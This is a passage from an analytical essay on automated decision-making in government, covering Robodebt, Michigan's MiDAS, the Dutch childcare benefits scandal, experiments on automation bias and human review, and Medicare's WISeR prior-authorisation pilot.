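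Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General advised the government that averaging could not support a debt without further evidence. In November, five years after its own lawyers' warning, the government stopped raising debts on that basis. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The New Daily (2023) puts the 2020 class-action settlement at A$1.2 billion, a total that overlaps with the refunds. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

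The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations and referred six people to Australia's new anti-corruption body. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them, both officials. One had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal's development as a minister and later became prime minister. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

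### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency needed money after the 2008 financial crisis. By 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency bought the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). From October 2013, MiDAS compared employers' wage records with workers' claims and decided whether a mismatch was fraud.

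*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS determined that workers had committed fraud. The system sent each worker a multiple-choice questionnaire. It treated failure to answer within 10 days online, or 14 by post, as deliberate fraud. It treated certain answers the same way, even from people who said they had not meant to give false information. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could take the money from tax refunds and wages. Many workers missed the notices, some because they no longer claimed benefits and had stopped checking their accounts. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, faced a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380 after she did not answer a questionnaire she said she hadn't known about.

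The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from an early review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a later, fuller count, which covers findings that nobody had appealed.

| Who handled the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
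|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 70%. In most of the reversed cases, the worker had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. So MiDAS had often detected a real overpayment but wrongly treated it as dishonesty, which it was not programmed to assess.

The 44% is not a good result for human involvement either. The comparison is rough because the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, and staff could apply the same decision rules as the computer.

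The agency had written those rules itself, and a vendor had coded them. According to a later ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice had gone unheeded. A consulting firm had recommended that an examiner review each proposed decision, but it also helped write the specification that required fully automatic decisions. The firm also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the finding seemed too punitive.

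The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions fairly quickly, in August 2015, after 22 months, because staff had warned that the system was finding fraud too often. In November, the US Department of Labor, which had been reviewing the agency, formally concluded that the practice broke federal regulations.

Compensation took much longer. The agency's review covered 49,910 people and led to refunds of more than $20.8 million, but those who had lost a home or gone bankrupt also wanted damages. The state argued that they couldn't sue for damages, but the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that they could. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that a judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, nearly nine years after the litigation began. WXYZ counted 3,206 people who qualified. A 2019 ruling had held claimants to a six-month deadline for suing,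 which the State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged had reduced the number eligible. Two supervisors whom the plaintiffs had sued as individuals escaped liability. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Chief Judge Sutton (2023) reasoned that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law.

The same agency later made the opposite mistake. State auditors found that it had made at least $3.9 billion in improper payments during the pandemic, according to Bridge Michigan.

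### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, much of the harm came from the law and how officials and judges interpreted it. Parents received childcare benefit in advance and paid part of the childcare cost themselves. If they couldn't document their full share, even when the missing amount was small, the tax authority demanded the whole year's benefit back. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019.

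From 2013, a self-learning model helped to choose who came under scrutiny. It scored applications for risk, and an official checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official was not told why an application had scored high. But many families came under suspicion through investigations of their childcare agencies rather than through the model.

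In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that the authority had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. Managers disregarded her memo. The National Ombudsman made similar criticisms that August. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few persistent members of parliament needed two more years to bring the matter to public attention. A parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts.

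The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. Two months later Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election, and he stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to prosecute the tax authority. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, and was still processing claims in 2025.

### How much was the software's fault?

Robodebt's online system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name didn't match. But fixing these defects would not have made averaging lawful. Staff ran the 2015 pilots by hand and still relied on the tax data to raise debts when people didn't respond. In Michigan, the computer applied the agency's rules as written, and state law at the time required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims. Dutch officials would have demanded full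 repayment however they had chosen the families.

Automation did make bad rules easy to apply. Under Australia's old system, a compliance officer who averaged a student's income would have had her file open and might have noticed that she had worked for only six months. The Michigan staff's reluctance to find fraud, which consultants saw as a problem to remove, looks more like the friction that Livermore defends, since the agency's own review later found that most of the people accused hadn't intended fraud.

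The evidence for the second premise is strongest on the power to question. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, and MiDAS issued accusations of intentional fraud that didn't explain why the fraud was considered intentional. The power to authorise was also weakened, mainly in Australia, where officials hid the scheme's central feature from cabinet. The cause was human deceit, which could also happen with a paper scheme. Dutch legislators, by contrast, had passed the harsh law themselves.

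The record on removal is mixed. Voters could still change governments, but few individuals faced consequences in any of the three countries. Spreading a decision among lawyers, managers and programmers probably makes blame harder to assign, although large bureaucracies had this problem long before computers. Software also gives people something else to blame. Levy and colleagues recount that when senior administrators came ahead of frontline workers for Covid-19 vaccines at Stanford's medical centre, staff blamed a "very complex algorithm", although it had followed the rules that decision-makers had set.

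### Amsterdam's experiment and the case for automation

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. Its Smart Check system scored welfare applications to help decide which to investigate. A joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* (2025) describes how the city chose a model whose workings staff could inspect, paid for outside reviews and consulted a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the project. When tests showed that the model wrongly flagged too many applicants without Dutch nationality, the developers adjusted the training data and the gap between them and Dutch applicants shrank.

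Then the city tried Smart Check on real applications for three months in 2023. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation. The city dropped it that November.

Smart Check is evidence against building such models, since a careful team with good intentions couldn't make this one fair. It is also evidence against the second premise, because a city government compared an automated system with its own staff, listened to critics and stopped before the system became routine. Michigan's agency could have run the same kind of trial before it used MiDAS to garnish wages.

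Refusing to automate also has drawbacks. A City Journal essay arguing for automation notes that Americans waited three to six months for a decision on disability benefits, with more than a million people in the queue. The essay gives no measured results from government, but researchers have found some elsewhere.

In April 2023, Michigan also began clearing eligible old convictions automatically. People previously had to apply, and the legal scholars J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020) that only 6.5% of those eligible had a conviction cleared within five years. The automatic programme soon covered more than a million convictions. The legislature had written the criteria into a statute, and the people affected nearly always want their convictions cleared.

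*Better Together?* (2025), by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a randomised trial in child protection covering 4,681 children. Some staff saw an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. Hospital visits for injuries fell by roughly 30% among children whose cases went to staff with access to the tool, and racial gaps in contact with the agency narrowed. A critic who wants to ban such tools has to explain why this large benefit isn't worth having. But the staff still made the decisions, so the trial supports giving officials better advice more than it supports replacing them.

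### How far does the evidence reach?

We can't infer from three disasters how often automation fails, because journalists and judges examine systems that have gone wrong rather than those that work. Some harm can also go unrecorded, since people who paid a false debt without complaint, or never learned why an official had picked them out, are seldom counted.

These cases are also a limited guide to modern AI because both systems used simpler technology. The lawyer Raymond Sun notes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system", and the judge in the *Cahoo* case called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". An auditor could have read either system's rules in an afternoon. A modern language model might have understood a letter explaining that a student had worked only until June, which neither older system could do,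 but the reasons for its decisions would be harder to inspect than a division sum.

Two well-documented cases from 2025 involve language models, though neither concerns an individual's benefit claim. In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 review of the software that automatically penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the review cited works that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from the judge in one of the two Robodebt cases. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and repaid part of its fee.

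The other case is from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where an engineer working for DOGE, the cost-cutting office, used a language model to pick out contracts the department could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the model read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer had no background in health care or government, but defined which services a veterans' hospital could do without in a few lines of plain-English instructions to the model. This is an example of the designers' discretion that Bovens and Zouridis described. The department said its staff reviewed contracts before ending them, but ProPublica found that some employees had only hours to justify keeping a contract, and only a sentence or two in which to do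 it.

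## Does human review keep people in charge?

The veterans' department told ProPublica that its staff had reviewed the contracts. This is the usual defence of automated government, that a person made the decision because a person approved the result. The law often relies on the same idea, as in the European right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Critics reject this idea in the argument's third premise, saying that an official who approves a machine's output does not give the public back its control.

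*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three roles for people. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, as an official does when signing every benefit refusal. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, as a manager does by halting it when refusals suddenly double. A person "over the loop" sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. Most of the experiments concern people in the loop.

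To do more than sign off on the system's decision, the official needs enough time to form her own view. She needs the family's file and the reason the system flagged it, which the Dutch officials who checked high-risk childcare claims did not get. She also needs the competence to recognise a mistake and the authority to refuse, without facing a penalty or extra work for refusing. If an agency demands a written justification for every override and none for an approval, agreeing is the safer choice for anyone with a queue of cases.

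Even an official with all of this can make decisions worse. Suppose a model decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong (the figures are invented). A reviewer who catches half of the errors corrects 50 decisions. If she also reverses 5% of the 900 correct decisions, she adds 45 errors, for a net gain of only five correct decisions. With this model, she improves the total only if she overrides wrong decisions at more than nine times the rate at which she overrides right ones. If the model's error rate falls to 1%, the rate must be more than 99 times as high. A more accurate model is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on, at least if all errors count equally.

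### Do people simply follow the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Psychologists first studied it in aviation. It produces errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because no alert sounded, and errors of commission, where someone acts on bad advice.

A study by Dratsch and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results.

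| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The review warns against applying the figures directly to clinics, because the researchers simulated the product and set its error rate.

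Research findings on government are less uniform. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, urge scholars to study how algorithms interact with the biases of officials and citizens. They had already run three experiments in the Netherlands, in which participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. If people trust machines too much, the first group should have followed the prediction more often than the second, but it did not.

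This doesn't contradict the mammogram study, because Dratsch's team compared good advice with bad advice, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a machine's advice with a person's. People may lean too heavily on advice from any source. The mammogram comparison matters more to the critics' argument, since a family wrongly refused a benefit is harmed even if the official would have trusted a bad human expert just as much.

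The second Dutch experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, or following advice when it matches a stereotype. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. An agency could therefore buy an unbiased model, require human review and still get biased decisions, because its reviewers accept bad scores more readily for people from negatively stereotyped groups.

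The third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it didn't find selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The evidence for selective adherence in government thus comes from ordinary citizens playing the part of decision-makers.

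Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's research centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI system or a biased one. The professionals largely ignored the advice, according to a summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024), which is part of the same centre. A later summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) adds that they were as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias somewhat, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected their choices. They did not simply approve what the AI recommended, but because they couldn't tell which system to overrule, they did not provide the protection against discrimination that lawmakers expect from oversight.

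### Judges and risk scores in Dane County

Most of these experiments used invented cases, but in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested a risk score on real ones. After an arrest, a court commissioner (a judicial officer) decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, which the commissioner may ignore.

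*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which a clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and the commissioner saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score, only for even-numbered cases. This made the assignment effectively random. In preliminary data on 1,891 people, the score had little overall effect on decisions or on how arrestees later behaved. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

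Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used slightly updated interim data to compare decisions with the recommendations.

| Commissioner's decision and the PSA's recommendation | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Commissioner more lenient than the PSA | 20.7% | 17.1% |
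| Commissioner harsher than the PSA | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Commissioners agreed with the PSA in 75.5% of cases when they saw its score, compared with 69.9% when they didn't. When they saw the score and went against it, they were usually more lenient. Seeing the score didn't make them any better at releasing people who would behave well and requiring bail from those who wouldn't. But following the PSA automatically would have been worse, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. Replacing the commissioner with a language model of the time would also have been worse.

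The final results, covering cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, are similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45% when the commissioner saw the score. Yet 28% of people in the group with the score committed a new offence before their case ended, against 27% in the group without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Days in jail and racial disparities didn't change measurably either. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA was poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County. They also estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested, so even an excellent score could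 have achieved little.

The trial counts against a simple version of the third premise. Commissioners read the scores, changed some decisions and otherwise relied on their own judgement, which was better than the scores. But they also worked in unusually good conditions. They had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, a hearing at which lawyers could speak, and a legal duty to consider matters outside the score, such as ties to the community. A benefits clerk reviewing flagged claims has few of these advantages.

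In a sister trial in Utah, judges decided from paper files, without a hearing or statements from lawyers or defendants. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 first arrests. Unlike the Dane County commissioners, the Utah judges were generally harsher than the score recommended. They required cash bail when the score recommended release in 52.7% of all cases if they couldn't see the score, and in 46.1% if they could. Among cases decided without the score, 14.0% of the people given cash bail against the recommendation were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those whom both judge and score would release. The judges may have noticed a danger that the score missed, or bail itself may have done harm. Imai and colleagues caution that raw rates like these can't show which decisions were correct.

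The reviewers in a single trial may also be unusual. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond differently to the score and examine how this affects a trial's estimates. A county that installs the same software may therefore get a different result if its judges defer more to the score.

### Reviewing what a language model writes

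Reviewers know that a risk score leaves things out because it is just a number, but a language model also gives them an argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident prose could make automation bias worse, though it found no study that tested this directly.

The best recent experiments on people who check a language model's work come from medicine and provide little direct evidence about civil servants. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors trained in the use of AI diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's recommendations. One group was offered error-free recommendations, while the other was offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed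 advice scored about 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment.

A drop of 14 points is serious for a patient. But the model's answers contained errors in half of the cases, so the drop would have been much larger if the doctors had copied them. Because the doctors caught many of the mistakes, both critics and defenders of human review could cite this trial. It doesn't show that doctors do worse with AI than without it, because both groups had access to the model.

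*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, found that more training protected junior radiologists from automation bias. The odds of this bias were about a tenth as high for the more advanced trainees as for the less advanced ones, but the simulation involved only 20 people.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in a working hospital system, looks more reassuring because it found no sign that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments. Some specialists received material that the chatbot had prepared before the consultation, and a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors who had received nothing. But the notes would also have looked similar if the specialists had ignored the material, and the trial wasn't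 designed to test whether the specialists would have caught a serious error.

These doctors had some advantages over a benefits official, because a specialist meets the patient and can order a test. An official checking a model's summary of an 80-page file has to read the file to find what the summary left out, and the agency bought the model to avoid that work.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

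Green (2021), a supporter of stronger regulation, makes the fullest case against human review. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some call for officials to keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. None of the last group defines meaningful oversight, and Green notes that "meaningful human control" is just as imprecise in debates about autonomous weapons.

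Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies require. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their officials do, then ask those officials to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. The obvious remedies often don't work well. In several experiments, explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

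Under some guidance, an official who agrees with the system too often doesn't count as really reviewing it. Green thinks this approach is mistaken about the problem, because rewarding disagreement doesn't make the disagreements correct. An agency that distrusts an algorithm enough to want staff to overrule it regularly should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

Green uses the *Loomis* ruling as an example of what this confusion leads to. The court allowed COMPAS scores because they might improve sentencing, yet it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without them. But the scores can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences. Green thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to put before a judge.

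He also objects on political grounds that a rule requiring human review makes a doubtful system look safe, so agencies can adopt it with less resistance. The rule also lets the agency and the vendor take credit for the system's accuracy when it works, and blame the employee who should have caught the mistake when it fails.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief and the vendors had chosen to introduce the technology, which the chief acknowledged was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more careful, but objects that they were blamed for a decision their superiors had made.

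That complaint would still apply if reviewers caught every error. A perfect reviewer can stop a false face match from leading to an arrest, but she can't decide whether the police should scan faces at all. Australia's tribunal reviewed Robodebt debts competently, one at a time, but did not stop the scheme. A legislature that thinks correcting individual cases is enough control may never examine the rule that produces the errors.

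Before using an algorithm, an agency would therefore have to show in writing, under Green's proposal, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of review works. The public would then have to approve the plan. Green doesn't want governments to remove people from the process or to ban every algorithm.

### When review does work

Green's claim about what people can't do is broader than the evidence now supports. He relied heavily on experiments with invented cases and on evidence about American judges who jailed people despite advice to release them. When the Dane County commissioners overrode the score, they were usually more lenient than it recommended, and their decisions were better than its recommendations.

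Child-protection staff in Allegheny County also did well. A technical fault made the county's tool display incorrect risk scores for some calls, which let researchers see whether staff noticed. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. Staff had other information about the family and experience with similar calls. Green himself cites this result as an exception.

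The design of the job seems to affect how much people rely on software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased this reliance, while having to account to others for their decisions reduced it. Green lists other methods that look promising, such as asking the official to record a provisional decision before she sees the system's. This is easy to try, although it uses some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

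Officials should check advice more or less closely depending on how accurate it is, not simply become more sceptical. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another randomised trial with doctors, calls this goal "trust calibration". An agency could measure it by adding known errors to an official's queue and counting how many she catches and how many correct results she reverses. In the invented example earlier, those two numbers determined whether the official's work was useful.

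The child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills, in which injuries fell, is another success for officials who work with a risk score. All these successes involve professionals who investigate cases and have information besides the machine's output. No comparable result supports review by a clerk who sees only the output she is supposed to check. The third premise looks right for that kind of review, and many automated benefit systems would leave officials doing it.

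### Who gets the blame when an algorithm errs?

Voters can punish a government for a bad automated decision only if they hold it responsible. Critics fear that politicians will blame the software to avoid responsibility. Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm" for Britain's exam-grading failure in 2020, and his education secretary stayed in office for another year.

Experiments give only limited support to this fear. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people could delegate a task that affected others. When the outcome was harmful, those who had delegated to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who had delegated to a person. This suggests that leaders have a selfish reason to automate unpopular decisions, though the participants weren't politicians and the stakes were small.

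*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers* (2024), by Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy, reports two survey experiments, on three representative American samples, about a judge who received advice from an algorithm and made a bad decision. The judge got about as much blame whether he followed the advice or rejected it, and advice from an algorithm reduced his blame no more than advice from other sources did. Respondents blamed him more if they thought he had abdicated his responsibility by agreeing with the machine.

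The public apparently still expects a judge to use his own judgment. But the survey told respondents who had made the decision and what advice he had received. Australians who received a Robodebt letter did not know which minister had approved the scheme, or that lawyers had questioned it. Software probably protects politicians more by making it hard to find out who decided what than by attracting blame itself, and an experiment that gives participants all the facts cannot measure that effect.

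### What public acceptance can and can't show

Surveys find public support for some government uses of AI, but that support may not extend to giving up the human control that critics defend. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults in June 2025, about seven in ten said AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, although half of all respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Someone who wants software to choose files for an official to read could give the same answer about fraud as someone who would let it stop payments.

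Answers also vary by country. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. About three-quarters of respondents in China and 51% of those in Europe were in favour, while 60% of Americans were opposed. Most respondents had probably not thought much about the idea before, and it is hard to know how many wanted an algorithm and how many were just tired of their politicians.

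In conjoint experiments, people choose between detailed proposals, so the results reveal more about what they value. Laszlo Horvath and colleagues (2023) ran one in Britain about AI systems for processing visas and parking permits. More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable, though for parking permits people preferred officials to have only limited discretion. Accuracy and a right of appeal also raised acceptance, while involving a private company lowered it.

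Answers like these are evidence about trust, which a government needs if people are to use its services and comply with its decisions. They don't prove legitimacy, because people can accept a system simply because they don't know how it works or never expect it to affect them. A majority's approval also gives the minority little reason to accept a system that wrongly refuses their claims. Australian voters re-elected their government in May 2019, while Robodebt was still raising unlawful debts. Distrust doesn't prove that a system is illegitimate either, since people may dislike a tax office that treats them lawfully and fairly.

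Respondents in Horvath's British study reacted to a description of human involvement and could not know whether the official would have the time or evidence to find a mistake. An agency could therefore win the public's trust and consent by adding a reviewer who catches almost nothing, and it would have little reason to check how well the review works.

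## What changes when a private firm owns the system?

If firms take public decisions out of view or make them hard to reverse, Horvath's respondents had good reason to rate a system lower because a company was involved. Robodebt and MiDAS don't settle whether firms do this, because in both schemes a public agency chose the harmful rules. Private ownership could still add to the harm. Agencies may make policy through purchases that few people watch, which bears on the argument's second premise. They may also come to depend on a supplier they can't replace, which bears on the fourth.

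### Buying a system, making a policy

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, of the University of California, Berkeley, identified the first of these problems in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). They argue that an agency buying a machine-learning system also adopts its designers' choices about what to aim for, which errors to risk and how much discretion to leave to staff. If officials wrote the same choices into a regulation, they would have to justify them and usually take public comments. But officials tend to treat procurement, or government purchasing, as a matter of price, features and delivery dates, so the vendor's engineers make the choices and keep making them as the system changes. US rulemaking law also exempts matters relating to contracts from its general requirement to take comments.

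A recent pilot in Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, shows where such choices arise. The pilot, called WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model), began in six states on 1 January 2026. Patients there now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, hired six technology companies to review the requests and invited them to use AI, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

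| Stage | Policy choice | Who could see it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | Which treatments need approval, and in which states | Anyone |
| Contract | How to pay the companies | Anyone, since CMS published the method |
| Configuration | What counts as enough proof that a patient needs the treatment | The company, and CMS if it asks |
| Update | Whether to change settings that refuse too many requests | The company, and CMS if it asks |
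| Renewal | Whether to add companies, regions and treatments | CMS, and Congress when it votes on funding |

In May, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress for review before it took effect.

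How the system is configured is harder for outsiders to follow. Medicare's coverage rules are public, but somebody has to decide whether a doctor's notes prove that a cheaper treatment has failed. A company that uses software for this decides in advance what proof the software will accept, and a patient may learn the standard only after being refused coverage. If the company later loosened the standard, new patients would be treated more generously than earlier ones, and neither group would be told. Caputo's proposed dossier, with public notice of important updates, would address this.

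Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (an API lets one program use another) that as AI takes on more decisions, the important question becomes how an agency configures and deploys its tools. They say agencies settle that question mainly through procurement, which gradually displaces legislation and public rulemaking. Political appointees can dominate a purchase more easily than a rulemaking, which depends on career civil servants. Both writers work at the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for a stronger civil service.

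WISeR supports part of this, since the choices became less visible as the purchase went on. But "displacing" overstates what anyone has shown. Goodwin and Salem rely on one dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and they don't count the rules that agencies would otherwise have written. Even before automation, agencies seldom used public rulemaking to decide how much proof is enough. Reviewers decided themselves or followed a staff manual. Procurement may be displacing those reviewers' judgement more than it displaces public debate.

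### Paid when the answer is no

The companies in WISeR earn a percentage of the savings they produce. GAO found that CMS calculates those savings from requests that didn't result in a paid claim. The regional contractors that normally process Medicare's claims recover only the cost of their reviews.

Suppose a treatment costs $1,000 and the company's share is 10% (both figures are invented). An approval earns the company nothing, while a refusal earns it $100, which CMS takes back if the patient wins on appeal. If one in five wrongly refused patients appeals and wins, the company still earns an average of $80 for each wrong refusal. The appeal rule reduces the reward for refusing wrongly but doesn't turn it into a loss. CMS also cuts the pay of companies that score badly on quality, and this could make wrong refusals unprofitable if the cuts are large enough and the quality measures pick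 up wrong refusals.

One reason to pay this way is that doctors often earn more by treating more, and a reviewer who is reimbursed the same amount whatever the decision has little reason to look hard for waste. CMS cited an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasted. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), federal health officials say that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, but doctors and patients describe the trial as "horrendous".

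Under the programme's rules, a human clinician must review every denial. A clinician can read the medical file and judge the treatment, so this review is more promising than a benefits clerk's check of a score. But the clinician reviews on behalf of a company that makes money if the denial stands, and none of the experiments on automation bias tested people in that position.

The early results are poor, though the problems have more to do with administration than with AI. Between January and March, CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal in Ohio, and CMS threatened to withhold the company's payments.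 CMS questioned the decisions themselves only in its letter to Virtix Health, in Washington state, which cited "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance.

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and replied that it had dealt with most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review.

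Patients seem to have waited longer. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that once took about two weeks from start to finish were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. The hospitals have a financial interest, because they lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, reports 5,944 denials and a wait of 83 days. The count doesn't measure how many denials were wrong, since CMS set up the programme to refuse some treatments. According to Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes much government use of automated decisions, says its records include reports of patient harm. On Hanson's more cautious reading, the warning letters don't establish that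 anyone lost necessary care.

Congress can still end WISeR. In June a House committee approved a bill to cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to end it. Otherwise it is due to last until the end of 2031.

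### Why outsiders can't see in

Some machine-learning models are opaque even to specialists, as Burrell pointed out. The law creates a separate obstacle by letting vendors withhold information they could easily hand over.

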